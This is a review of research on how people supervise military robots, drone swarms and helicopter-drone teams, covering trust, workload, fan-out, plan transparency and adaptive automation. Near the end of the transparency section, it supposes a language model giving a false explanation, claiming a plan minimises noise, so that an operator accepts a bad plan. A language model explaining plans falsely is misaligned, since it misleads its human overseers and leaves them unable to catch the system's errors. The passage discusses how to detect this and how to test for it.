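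The researchers also trained an algorithm to detect from wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used the gunner's wrist movement, not heart rate or skin conductance.

On the questionnaires, cadets rated their trust in the weapon's automation at about 4.5 out of 7, below their other ratings of confidence and trust, which ranged from 5.3 to 5.8. In the faster exercise, crews that hit targets sooner tended to trust the weapon more (a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust). Schaefer and colleagues concluded that success builds trust, but crews that already trusted the automation may also have let it do more of the aiming and so hit targets sooner. The correlation itself is uncertain because it comes from only 12 crews and has a reported p-value of 0.06.

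### Live fire at Fort Carson

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested Robotic Combat Vehicles with live ammunition. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight soldiers worked in pairs, an operator and a gunner, to run four robots from inside modified armoured vehicles. Four more soldiers crewed the armoured vehicles, so the four robots took twelve soldiers in total.

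Three of the four robot crews scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points. The least experienced crew scored 299, because it was slow to identify targets and fire. Yet the soldiers gave the robots low ratings for trust, even in a group that mostly shot well:

| Rating of the robot, from 1 to 7 | Robot operators | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Safe | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Trustworthy | 1.6 | 3.5 |
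| Autonomous | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the automation, even after substantial training. The gunnery scores therefore show that crews could hit targets with a remote vehicle, but not that its automation helped them.

The soldiers had reasons for caution, though this looks like disuse. Displays malfunctioned, the robots had a speed limit when driving themselves, and the systems may not have shown what was wrong when they failed. Brewer and colleagues did not report how the automation would have performed if the soldiers had used it more, so the low ratings may have been well calibrated.

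The gunners also rated the robot's self-driving poorly, though they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners. If so, one soldier's bad experience can lower a whole crew's trust, and researchers should be careful about treating crew members' ratings as independent.

The researchers also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", usually made up 6–8% of the crew's speech, but only about 4% in the lowest-scoring run. The researchers suggest that the share of such words may indicate how well a team is working. But four runs are very few, and a crew that spots fewer targets has less to say about seeing them.

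The Army never fielded the vehicle. Textron won the competition to build it with its Ripsaw M3, according to Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025). The Army soon cancelled development, as officials confirmed in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. By August 2025, a successor effort was seeking commercial robotic vehicles for no more than $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. The limit suggests that cost was a concern.

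Work on less ambitious ground robots continued in 2026. The Army picked companies to develop robots for resupply and breaching obstacles (Defense Daily, *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*). The Defense Department also planned a joint ground-robot demonstration in North Dakota for mid-October (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*).

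### Fan-out: how many vehicles one operator can manage

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can manage, based on how long each can be left alone. Suppose a vehicle runs unattended for N seconds (its neglect time) and then needs I seconds of attention (its interaction time). While it runs alone, the operator has time to attend to N ÷ I other vehicles. Adding the original vehicle gives

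fan-out = N ÷ I + 1.

With 60 seconds of neglect time and 15 seconds of interaction time, the operator can manage 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 vehicles. Interactions with the same vehicle start 75 seconds apart, which is exactly enough time for five interactions.

This schedule leaves no time for anything else. An operator who returns to a vehicle after a minute may first have to work out where it is and what it was doing, while the vehicle waits. If this adds 15 seconds of waiting to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

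Vehicles also wait because more than one can need help at the same time. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which the operator helps one vehicle at a time, and neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with averages of 60 and 15 seconds.

| Vehicles | Average wait for help | Time the operator is busy | Vehicles running unaided, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 s | 55% | 2.2 |
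| 5 | 19 s | 80% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 49 s | 97% | 3.9 |

With five vehicles, the average wait is already longer than the interaction. Going from five vehicles to eight adds less than one running vehicle, because most of the extra ones wait in the queue. Unlike the time an operator spends reorienting, queueing time doesn't use up the operator's capacity, because the operator is helping another vehicle. Subtracting queueing time from fan-out is one way to avoid idle vehicles.

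*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a similar levelling off in early experiments by Olsen and Wood. People assigned goals to simulated search robots, and returns diminished above about eight robots. Olsen and Wood thought this number would depend heavily on the task.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, cite an earlier finding that one operator can actively control at most four drones without excessive waits or a loss of situation awareness. In their own experiment, which used the tornado search-and-rescue task described earlier, the 28 participants did worse with eight drones than with four. The eight-drone missions also covered nearly twice the area, so the number of drones was not the only difference.

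Researchers still use fan-out to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drone fleets, found that each drone went an average of 263 seconds before needing another interaction. A manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including 5 for the pilot to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. The study used this estimate to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15.

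Average workload can understate how hard a large fleet is to supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot needed help with four manipulation tasks and calculated that one person supervising ten such robots would be busy 9–31% of the time, depending on the task. But it notes that these averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. A supply robot can often stop safely until someone is free, but an armed robot under fire may be destroyed while it waits.

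### One commander and a swarm

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme held six field exercises at military urban training sites. Swarms of small drones and wheeled robots, most costing a few thousand dollars each, searched a mock town for a high-value target. Printed codes represented civilians, enemies and explosives, and some had radio beacons that could disable a robot.

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders from one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander on duty wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan in advance. The commander launched it in stages and could then add orders, such as to surveil a particular building. Software chose nearby robots with the right equipment,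 and the robots planned their own routes. In an Oregon State University release, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

The answer to the title's question was yes, but both numbers in it need qualification. The single human had a lot of help from other team members, who told the commander what to do next, set out the robots, changed drone batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that relayed orders. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), split its work into five roles, with different people planning the mission and operating the swarm.

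Some of the hundred robots were simulated, and the hundred did not all move at once. On 16 November, the commander had 91 real robots and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. Simulated ones later helped bring the count to 103 different vehicles.

### Estimating workload from body sensors

The commanders wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that captured features of their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. Adams and colleagues added a value for visual workload, weighted the components equally and scaled the result to a range of 0 to 100. They counted scores of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

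The system produced 12,181 usable estimates, one every five seconds. Of these, 377 were in the overload range, or 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%). That is about half an hour in 17 hours. No estimate was in the underload range. Eight of the twelve recorded shifts included some overload, but it did not simply rise with the number of robots:

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
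|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13th | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16th | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | Up to 118 real and 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18th, 1:30 p.m., two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

The highest rate came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles, which the team ran in a hotel conference room because of rain. The commander who wore the sensors showed no overload with the largest swarm, but had divided the area with a second commander. The first commander said sharing the job lowered the workload, while the second, who wore no sensors that day, said having to coordinate raised it.

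### What triggered overload

On 16 November, important visitors watched the exercise, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. Launched together, the robots blocked each other's paths. The commander would normally have let them resolve this themselves, but this time intervened early with new orders. The workload estimate reached 70, the highest of the exercise, while the commander was trying to find out which robots were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out. Later that morning, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while working out how many robots were still active and how many drones needed batteries.

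The longest episode came the next day and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. The communications network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders by hand to simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, strong winds brought down some drones. The commander's workload rose again because the display was not receiving the robots' positions and the commander could not order the remaining drones of that type home until it did.

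In interviews, one commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots. In some shifts, the software could assign real drones to an order meant only for simulated ones, which might have endangered people in the launch area. The commander therefore had to select vehicles one at a time. Both commanders said that selecting vehicles individually added to their workload, as did conversations with teammates. When they could not trust the automation, they had to do its work themselves and had little attention left for the mission as a whole.

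These accounts are stronger evidence of what makes the job hard than the 3.1% figure is of how often it becomes too hard. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a constant average for visual workload, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter often failed, and they filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. The neural networks came from a laboratory task in which one person supervised a single aircraft. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, so nerves may have caused some of the overload recorded in front of the visitors.

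The sensor-based estimates also differed from the commanders' own accounts. The commander who felt red lined accounted for 114 of the overload estimates, while the other accounted for 263 but did not recall being too overloaded to perform well. Both had helped develop the system and used it several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might find the job considerably harder.

### Why a swarm can exceed the fan-out limit

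Fan-out assumes that the operator deals with each vehicle separately, but OFFSET commanders mostly gave orders to groups. If one 15-second order keeps ten robots busy for 60 seconds, the formula still allows five orders per cycle, which together cover 50 robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET interface in which the user draws where the swarm should concentrate and the robots spread out to match, so a larger swarm requires no extra drawing.

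Problems with individual robots still increase with the size of the swarm. Suppose each robot gets stuck once every half-hour and the commander needs 30 seconds to free it. Sixty robots would then take up all the commander's time, however efficient the group orders were. A swarm of a hundred is possible only if the robots solve most of their own problems or the commander can accept losing some. The number of robots may also matter in itself. In *From One to Many* (2024), people working with a robot swarm found the task harder when more of its robots were active, especially in longer sessions.

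A commander who gives group orders also knows less about each robot. The OFFSET display grouped robots by task, and the commander had to point at one to see its battery level, equipment and current order. Robots inside buildings were out of contact. At one point, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and a commander described the team as "flying blind."

That may be acceptable when a cheap drone is looking for printed codes. With an armed robot, the commander may need to know exactly where it is and what it is aiming at, and checking this for each robot again limits how many robots one person can control. Adams and colleagues did not test how much the commanders knew about individual robots, for example with freeze probes.

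## Explaining the machine's plan: the IMPACT experiments on transparency

When the OFFSET commanders could not trust the software to pick robots, they had to pick them one at a time, which added to their workload. One possible remedy is transparency, which means showing the operator what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. With it, a commander might have seen that the software was about to send a real drone on a task meant for simulated ones. But reading explanations takes attention, so transparency could easily increase workload. US military researchers studied this trade-off in a project called IMPACT.

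### Plays and plans

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) was a Defense Department project to let one operator manage a mixed group of uncrewed air, ground and surface vehicles, for example to defend a base. The operator used short commands to call "plays", which were templates for common tasks, such as scouting a road with two aircraft and a ground robot. Planning software, which the researchers called an agent, then chose the vehicles and routes. The agent could also suggest a play.

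This saves a lot of work, but it hides the reasons for the plan. If the agent sends a distant boat instead of a nearby one, it may have made a mistake, or the nearby boat may lack the right sensor. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed three levels of information that a display could give the operator:

| Level | What the operator learns | Example for IMPACT |
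|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing | The goal, the vehicles' fuel and the proposed routes |
| 2 | Why | Larger icons for vehicles that suit the task better |
| 3 | What the agent predicts, and with what uncertainty | The chance of success, with wide margins around a path that a vehicle may not follow exactly |

The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: noticing, understanding and anticipating. But Chen and colleagues did not think an operator would always need all three levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had tested this idea.

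Chen and colleagues also did not expect transparency to always increase trust, since seeing more of an unreliable agent's workings should make people trust it less. Transparency works if it leads operators to accept more of an agent's good plans and reject more of its bad ones.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the three levels in a laboratory simulation, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). College students each managed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. For every mission, a simulated agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as backup. Participants had to consider the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities as well as the commander's intent. They also received four intelligence messages before each mission, two of which were relevant.

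Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as a change in the commander's intent. The simplest display showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third added predictions and their uncertainty, using faded wedges and icons, along with notes such as a warning that fog might affect speed.

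The table uses the rates in Bhaskara's review. The last column combines them according to the experiment's mix of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

| Information displayed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

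When shown only the basic plan, participants did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always choosing Plan A. Adding reasons helped them accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often. The fullest display did not reliably change their acceptance of right advice any further, but it reduced their acceptance of wrong advice from 33% to 19%.

Seeing the agent's reasons could help participants because they had information that the agent lacked. For example, if the display shows that the agent chose a boat for its speed, but the participant has just learned from a message that the commander wants a quiet approach, the participant can see that the plan rests on the wrong priority. If both had worked from the same faulty information, the explanation would have helped the participant catch far fewer errors.

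The results also depend on how often the agent is wrong. Even with the fullest display, participants rejected 11% of the right recommendations. If they kept the same rates with an agent that was right 95% of the time, then in 100 missions they would catch four of the five bad plans but reject about ten good ones. They would choose correctly 89 times, compared with 95 for someone who accepted everything. At these rates, reviewing the recommendations is better than accepting them all only if the agent is right less than about 88% of the time. Operators would probably accept more advice from a better agent, and one bad plan may do more harm than several needless rejections. But the experiment cannot show how much explanations help with a highly reliable agent.

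Neither response time nor NASA-TLX workload increased with transparency. Mercado and colleagues measured trust with a modified version of the Jian checklist. Participants' trust in the agent's analysis did not change with transparency, but they trusted its recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest, even though the agent was wrong equally often with both.

Higher trust in an equally unreliable agent is not in itself an improvement by Chen and colleagues' standard. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that people may come to trust an agent's ability to recognise its own limits. This would explain how participants could trust the agent more while rejecting more of its bad advice.

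### Does showing uncertainty help?

Mercado and colleagues added predictions and uncertainty at the same time, so their results cannot show which one helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues ran a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the first display gave the plan and reasons, the second added predictions, and the third added uncertainty.

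Participants made the best decisions with the fullest display, and their workload again did not rise significantly. But the reliable improvement was between the first and third displays, which differed in both predictions and uncertainty. The follow-up therefore did not establish what uncertainty contributed by itself, although it separated the two on the screen. Stowers and colleagues also list the conditions differently, as basic information, reasoning and uncertainty, with no separate step for predictions.

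This time, participants took longer to respond when they had more to read. They also found the display with uncertainty the least usable, and they trusted the agent's suggestions most when uncertainty was not shown. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface based on the same model, similarly found that performance rose as usability appeared to fall. A designer who only asked operators which display they liked might remove the information that helped them reject bad plans.

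Two related projects suggest that the benefit of extra detail depends on the task. In one, participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. In freeze-probe tests, participants understood and anticipated the robot's behaviour better when its display included predictions, but adding information about uncertainty did not help further. Of the five early transparency studies in Bhaskara's review, this was the only one that measured situation awareness.

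In the other project, participants guided a convoy while answering messages and watching for threats. An agent sometimes recommended a new route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave the age of that information, such as one hour, the improvement disappeared. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago, for example, may or may not still be there.

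A second convoy experiment gave participants information about both routes. Explanations no longer clearly helped participants overall, and they seemed to hurt the performance of those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. The convoy participants were busier than those in the IMPACT experiments, so the convoy results may better indicate how explanations would affect operators in a busy command post.

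### Showing the aid's confidence

An operator may not have time to read reasons for every recommendation, but showing how confident the aid is in each one is quicker. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that continually updated the system's confidence and showed how it had changed over time. Taylor (2022) reports in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* that the display improved trust calibration compared with giving users only the system's overall reliability.

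Taylor also presents a definition by Okamura and Yamada that makes the reason clear. Let P_auto be the probability that the aid gets a task right, P_man the probability that the operator would get it right alone, and P_trust the operator's estimate of P_auto. Then

overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

Under this definition, a wrong estimate matters only if it leads the operator to prefer the worse judge. The better judge can also change from one case to the next. In an invented example, an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator working alone would be right in 75. An operator who knows only these averages should accept all of the aid's answers and get 80 right. Now suppose the display shows high confidence in 60 cases, of which the aid gets 57 right, and low confidence in the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. The operator can accept the aid's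 answers in the first 60 cases and judge the other 40 alone. If the operator gets 75% of those 40 right, the total rises to 87.

As with any second check, the gain from the operator's review disappears if the operator and the machine find the same cases hard. For example, fog that makes a classifier uncertain may also hide the target from a person looking at the camera feed.

Even knowing a system's average reliability may not be enough. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. Participants could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some participants, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right.

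Some participants learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response. They trusted the inaccurate drone less than the others, whereas uninformed participants trusted all four about equally. Although the informed participants' trust was better calibrated, they did not perform better. One reason could be that people who know a drone is 70% accurate know to watch it, but not which of its labels are wrong.

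Confidence estimates are hard to produce and display well. Taylor describes a prototype for a fighter whose software flies the aircraft in a dogfight. The prototype displays the software's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The designers found this estimate hard to compute, and it is useful only if it is reliable. The software could also revise its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the changes enough for a pilot to follow them.

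The format of uncertainty information also matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 95% to 99% looks small, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks large. They recommend ranges or graphics over bare probabilities, though they acknowledge that the research is inconsistent. They also describe an experiment in which Rovira and colleagues used green, yellow and red to show the reliability of the factors behind a recommendation. Under high task demands, performance fell less among participants who saw the colours than among those who did not. This is encouraging for busy operators, who can read a colour much faster than a paragraph.

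### Advice, consent or veto

How much work an aid saves also depends on what the operator must do with its recommendation. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four levels of autonomy in a simulated search for a safe convoy route. Each participant supervised four drones that flew themselves and photographed possible targets, and had to make sure the map correctly showed which targets were friendly, enemy or neutral.

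In the manual condition, the drones found targets but did not suggest labels. In the advice condition, they suggested a label and the participant selected one. In the consent condition, the software selected the label in advance and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the software entered the label and the participant could review it afterwards. Every participant completed one five-minute mission in each condition, in varying order. In each mission, the drones missed two of 26 targets and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two of the 24 they found.

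| Condition | Targets correctly identified | NASA-TLX workload | Distress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 |

Consent and veto reduced workload and distress and improved accuracy compared with advice and manual work. Advice did not significantly improve any of the three measures over manual work, which is awkward because many decision aids offer this kind of help. Participants given advice still had to inspect the picture and select a label, and some said the suggestion saved them little effort.

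A problem with veto is hard to see in the average scores. As the software took over more of the labelling, participants left more of its errors uncorrected, and they left the most in the veto condition. If the accuracy score covers all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing in that condition would have scored 85%. The average of 88.5% would then mean people fixed only about one of the drones' four errors per mission. Participants chose the wrong convoy route four times in the manual condition, never with advice, once with consent and twice with veto, but these numbers are too small to rank the conditions.

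Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. Rebensky and colleagues also counted how often people took their own photographs, which they treated as a sign of distrust, and found that people did so most often when given advice. But people may take more photographs simply because they have more time. The analysis excluded eight of the 49 people who completed the study, six of whom had unusual trust ratings or numbers of photographs. Excluding those six may have hidden real differences in trust.

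The drones' labels came without explanations. Rebensky and colleagues suggest adding confidence ratings so that operators know which labels to review. These ratings could be particularly useful with veto, which gives operators time to check labels but no indication of which ones to check.

### How far the results apply

Mercado et al., Stowers et al. and Rebensky et al. did not test trained crews under realistic pressure, and more than half of Rebensky et al.'s participants had no experience with drones. Soldiers may already know why a route is dangerous, or may interpret the same warning differently than these participants did.

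*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant crews in full simulators. The first two found benefits from making the automation of individual plant components more transparent. The third, in which an automated agent took control of plant operations, did not follow the same pattern. That agent resembles IMPACT's planner more than the component automation does, so the first two experiments only modestly support explaining whole plans.

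Time pressure may be a bigger obstacle. Bhaskara called for experiments on whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the effects of transparency. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a study of automated target classification in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but slowed decisions and increased workload. Transparency also raised workload in an Army helicopter experiment described in the next section. An operator choosing a patrol route can probably spare a few more seconds, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in total.

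The IMPACT experiments also gave participants truthful explanations. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the recommendation could be wrong, but the information supporting it was always accurate. This is harder to guarantee with language models, which can write fluent explanations that are false, or give sensible reasons that had nothing to do with how the software chose the plan.

If an agent overlooks the commander's order for a quiet approach, a truthful explanation of its plan will mention speed, coverage and sensors but not noise, and the operator may notice the omission. A language model might add that the route minimises noise, because a good explanation would normally include that. The operator would then have a reason to accept the bad plan, and may be more likely to accept it than with no explanation. Participants' success in rejecting 81% of wrong advice is therefore weak evidence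 of how well they would do with explanations generated by a language model.

The risk is easier to control if a separate planner makes the plan and a language model only describes it. Software can then check a claim such as "this is the fastest boat" against the speeds the planner used. When the same language model produces both the plan and the explanation, there may be no separate record to check. An experiment on such a system would need to pair good and bad plans with true and false explanations, and show some plans without any explanation. It could then measure whether operators are more likely to accept a bad plan with a false explanation than with none.

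## Helicopter crews and automation that adapts to workload

Participants in the IMPACT experiments reviewed a plan for every mission, whether they were busy or not. Adaptive automation instead responds to the operator's estimated state, taking on tasks when operators seem overloaded and handing them back when they have too little to do. A fixed level of automation can't do both, because a setting that gives a crew enough help during a difficult landing may leave them idle on the flight home.

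Automation that adapts to workload could help helicopter crews who command drones. In a two-seat transport helicopter, one pilot flies while the pilot in command plans the mission, talks on the radio and manages the aircraft's systems. A pilot in command who also directs several drones scouting the route has to follow events in several places at once and has less attention for the helicopter, so the pilot flying has to take on more of the cockpit work.

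An adaptive system works in a loop. It monitors what the operator is doing or how their body is responding, estimates their workload from those signals, and reassigns tasks. This changes the workload, which the system then estimates again.

A simple version takes a task away from the pilot when workload rises above an upper threshold and returns one when workload falls below a lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the drop in workload from automating any one task. Suppose the upper threshold is 28, the lower is 25, and automating the radio removes 6 points. When workload reaches 30, the system takes over the radio and workload drops to 24. Because 24 is below the lower threshold, the system returns the radio at once, workload climbs back to 30, and the pilot keeps losing and regaining the same task.

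### An artificial crew member

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, built a more elaborate version for helicopter crews with drones. They designed this "associate system" to behave like a third crew member who leaves the pilots alone for as long as possible.

The system tracks where the pilots look, which buttons and controls they use, and what they say. It compares these signals with a task model, a machine-readable list of everything the crew might have to do. It then infers which tasks each pilot is performing at that moment, such as flying a takeoff while looking for the helicopter's position on the map.

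The system also determines what the pilots should be doing by breaking each step of the mission plan into the same small tasks. If the plan calls for a task and nobody has done it in time, the system counts it as neglected.

To estimate workload, the system stores eight numbers for every task, one for each kind of mental resource the task might use. Four cover seeing and hearing, each split into spatial and verbal information. Two cover spatial and verbal thinking, and two cover responding by hand and by voice. Tasks that compete for the same resource interfere with each other, so the system adds a penalty for these conflicts.

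In a simplified example with invented numbers, flying a takeoff takes 3 for spatial vision, 2 for spatial thinking and 3 for the hands, or 8 in total. Finding the helicopter on the map takes 3 for spatial vision and 2 for spatial thinking. Listening to a radio message takes 2 for verbal hearing and 3 for verbal thinking. Each resource that two tasks share adds a penalty of 2.

| Tasks at the same time | Sum of demands | Conflict penalty | Workload |
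|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff and radio message | 8 + 5 = 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Takeoff and map search | 8 + 5 = 13 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 17 |

With a threshold of 15, only the second pair counts as overload, although the separate demands are equal. The estimate also shows which tasks cause the overload. A heart-rate sensor might show that a pilot is under strain, but not that taking over the map search would help more than taking over the radio.

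The system repeats this calculation for tasks that are due in the next few minutes, so it can act before an overload happens. Predicted overload is one of three things that can trigger an intervention. The others are a neglected task and a critical event, such as a system failure or a threat to a drone. What the system does next depends on whether the crew can cope:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
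| The crew is already dealing with the problem | None |
| The crew has missed the problem but has the capacity to deal with it | A message appears and the display highlights the relevant objects |
| The crew does not have the capacity | The system offers a solution that takes one button press, or raises the level of automation |
| The crew does not have the capacity and the risk is high | The system does the task itself and announces it aloud |

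### What happened in the simulator

The Munich researchers tested the system with experienced military helicopter pilots in a mission simulator. In one mission, the pilot in command was busy with one drone's reconnaissance and forgot to send another to scout the next part of the route. The system predicted an overload and had the planning software propose the missing task. Because the helicopter was about to enter the unscouted area, the system accepted the proposal without waiting for the pilot.

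In another mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot flying was handling the takeoff and searching the map, and had not started the after-takeoff checklist, which switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The system took over the checklist. The pilot rated the timing 6 out of 7 and the clarity of the system's actions 5 out of 7.

The researchers reviewed 45 interventions with the crews. The pilots felt supported in 84% of cases, found 87% of the interventions useful and thought the type of help suited the situation in 93%. They clearly understood which type of help they were getting in only 78%. Several times, the system saved the simulated helicopter, for example by extending the landing gear just before touchdown.

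These results are promising, but they don't show how much better the crews performed with the system, because no crew flew the same missions without it. The researchers chose an exploratory study because few qualified pilots were available and no two missions unfolded in the same way. The ratings also cover only the moments when the system intervened, so they would not reveal an overload it failed to detect. The landing-gear incident is better evidence than the ratings, because the gear was still up just before touchdown when the system intervened. However, a crew that expects the system to catch such mistakes might make more of them.

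### Keeping track of more drones

An operator can lose track of a drone without being overloaded, so the Munich group has also tried to estimate operators' awareness from their gaze. *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* describes software that compares what a pilot has probably noticed with the actual state of the aircraft and mission, and alerts the pilot when the two differ too much. The alerts improved performance when pilots could not have predicted a change in that state.

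Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, used gaze to study how awareness changes as drones are added. Five military helicopter pilots sat in a simulator, without having to fly, and assigned 44 tasks to drones on a touchscreen map, starting with one drone and working up to seven. Occasionally, an instruction to look at a particular drone appeared on a side screen. The researchers measured how long the pilot's eyes took to settle on the drone after leaving the side screen, on the theory that a pilot who knows where a drone is will look straight at it.

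| Drones | Responses | Median time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots could keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven the researchers had expected, because responses slowed between two drones and three. The data are too weak to support this, since no two conditions differed significantly and the median response with four drones was almost as fast as with two. The researchers also reported that response times became more variable as drones were added, but the times varied nearly as much with two drones as with seven. They blamed the slow responses with two drones on too little training. Since every pilot started with few drones and ended with many, practice could also have hidden some of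 the effect of adding drones.

Recordings of individual eye movements show that when pilots knew where a drone was, they looked at it almost immediately. When they were less sure, they often looked first at a different object, usually one they had dealt with recently, and then at the right one. This suggests that pilots sometimes confuse one drone with another instead of forgetting where it is. Such a mix-up causes a delay of only a fraction of a second when the task is to look at a drone, but it could be serious if the pilot sends an order to the wrong one.

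Knowing a drone's location is also only a small part of awareness. A pilot can find the drone on a map in half a second without knowing what it is doing or where it will go next, and the experiment did not test either kind of knowledge.

### When aviators switch automation on

Two studies from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory examined how aviators respond when a system offers to take over a task. Both used a desktop multitasking test with no helicopter or drones to control. Participants did four tasks at once: press a button when a light came on, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, hold a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level. Software could take over any of these tasks.

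Ranes and colleagues gave the test to 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. They could switch the automation on whenever they wanted, and the software also prompted them to do so when their performance on a task fell below a threshold.

The aviators scored 1.06 points higher for each additional 10% of task time with automation switched on (p < .001). Automation use had no measurable relationship with perceived workload (p = .957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over. Another possibility is that the aviators used automation most when they were busiest, and the relief it gave cancelled out the higher workload that led them to use it.

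Before the trials, aviators answered a questionnaire about how much they trust automation in general, and after each trial they rated their trust in this system on the Jian checklist. Aviators who trusted automation more in general also trusted the system more (p = .047). But neither score predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed prompts. With a sample of 17, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, though most of the p-values were far from significant.

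Circumstances predicted their behaviour better. Aviators followed prompts more often when their workload was high, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they complied and 15.9 when they did not (p < .001). What they handed over without a prompt depended on the task:

| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on automation unprompted |
|---|---|
| Fuel management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking with the joystick | 51 of 68 (75%) |
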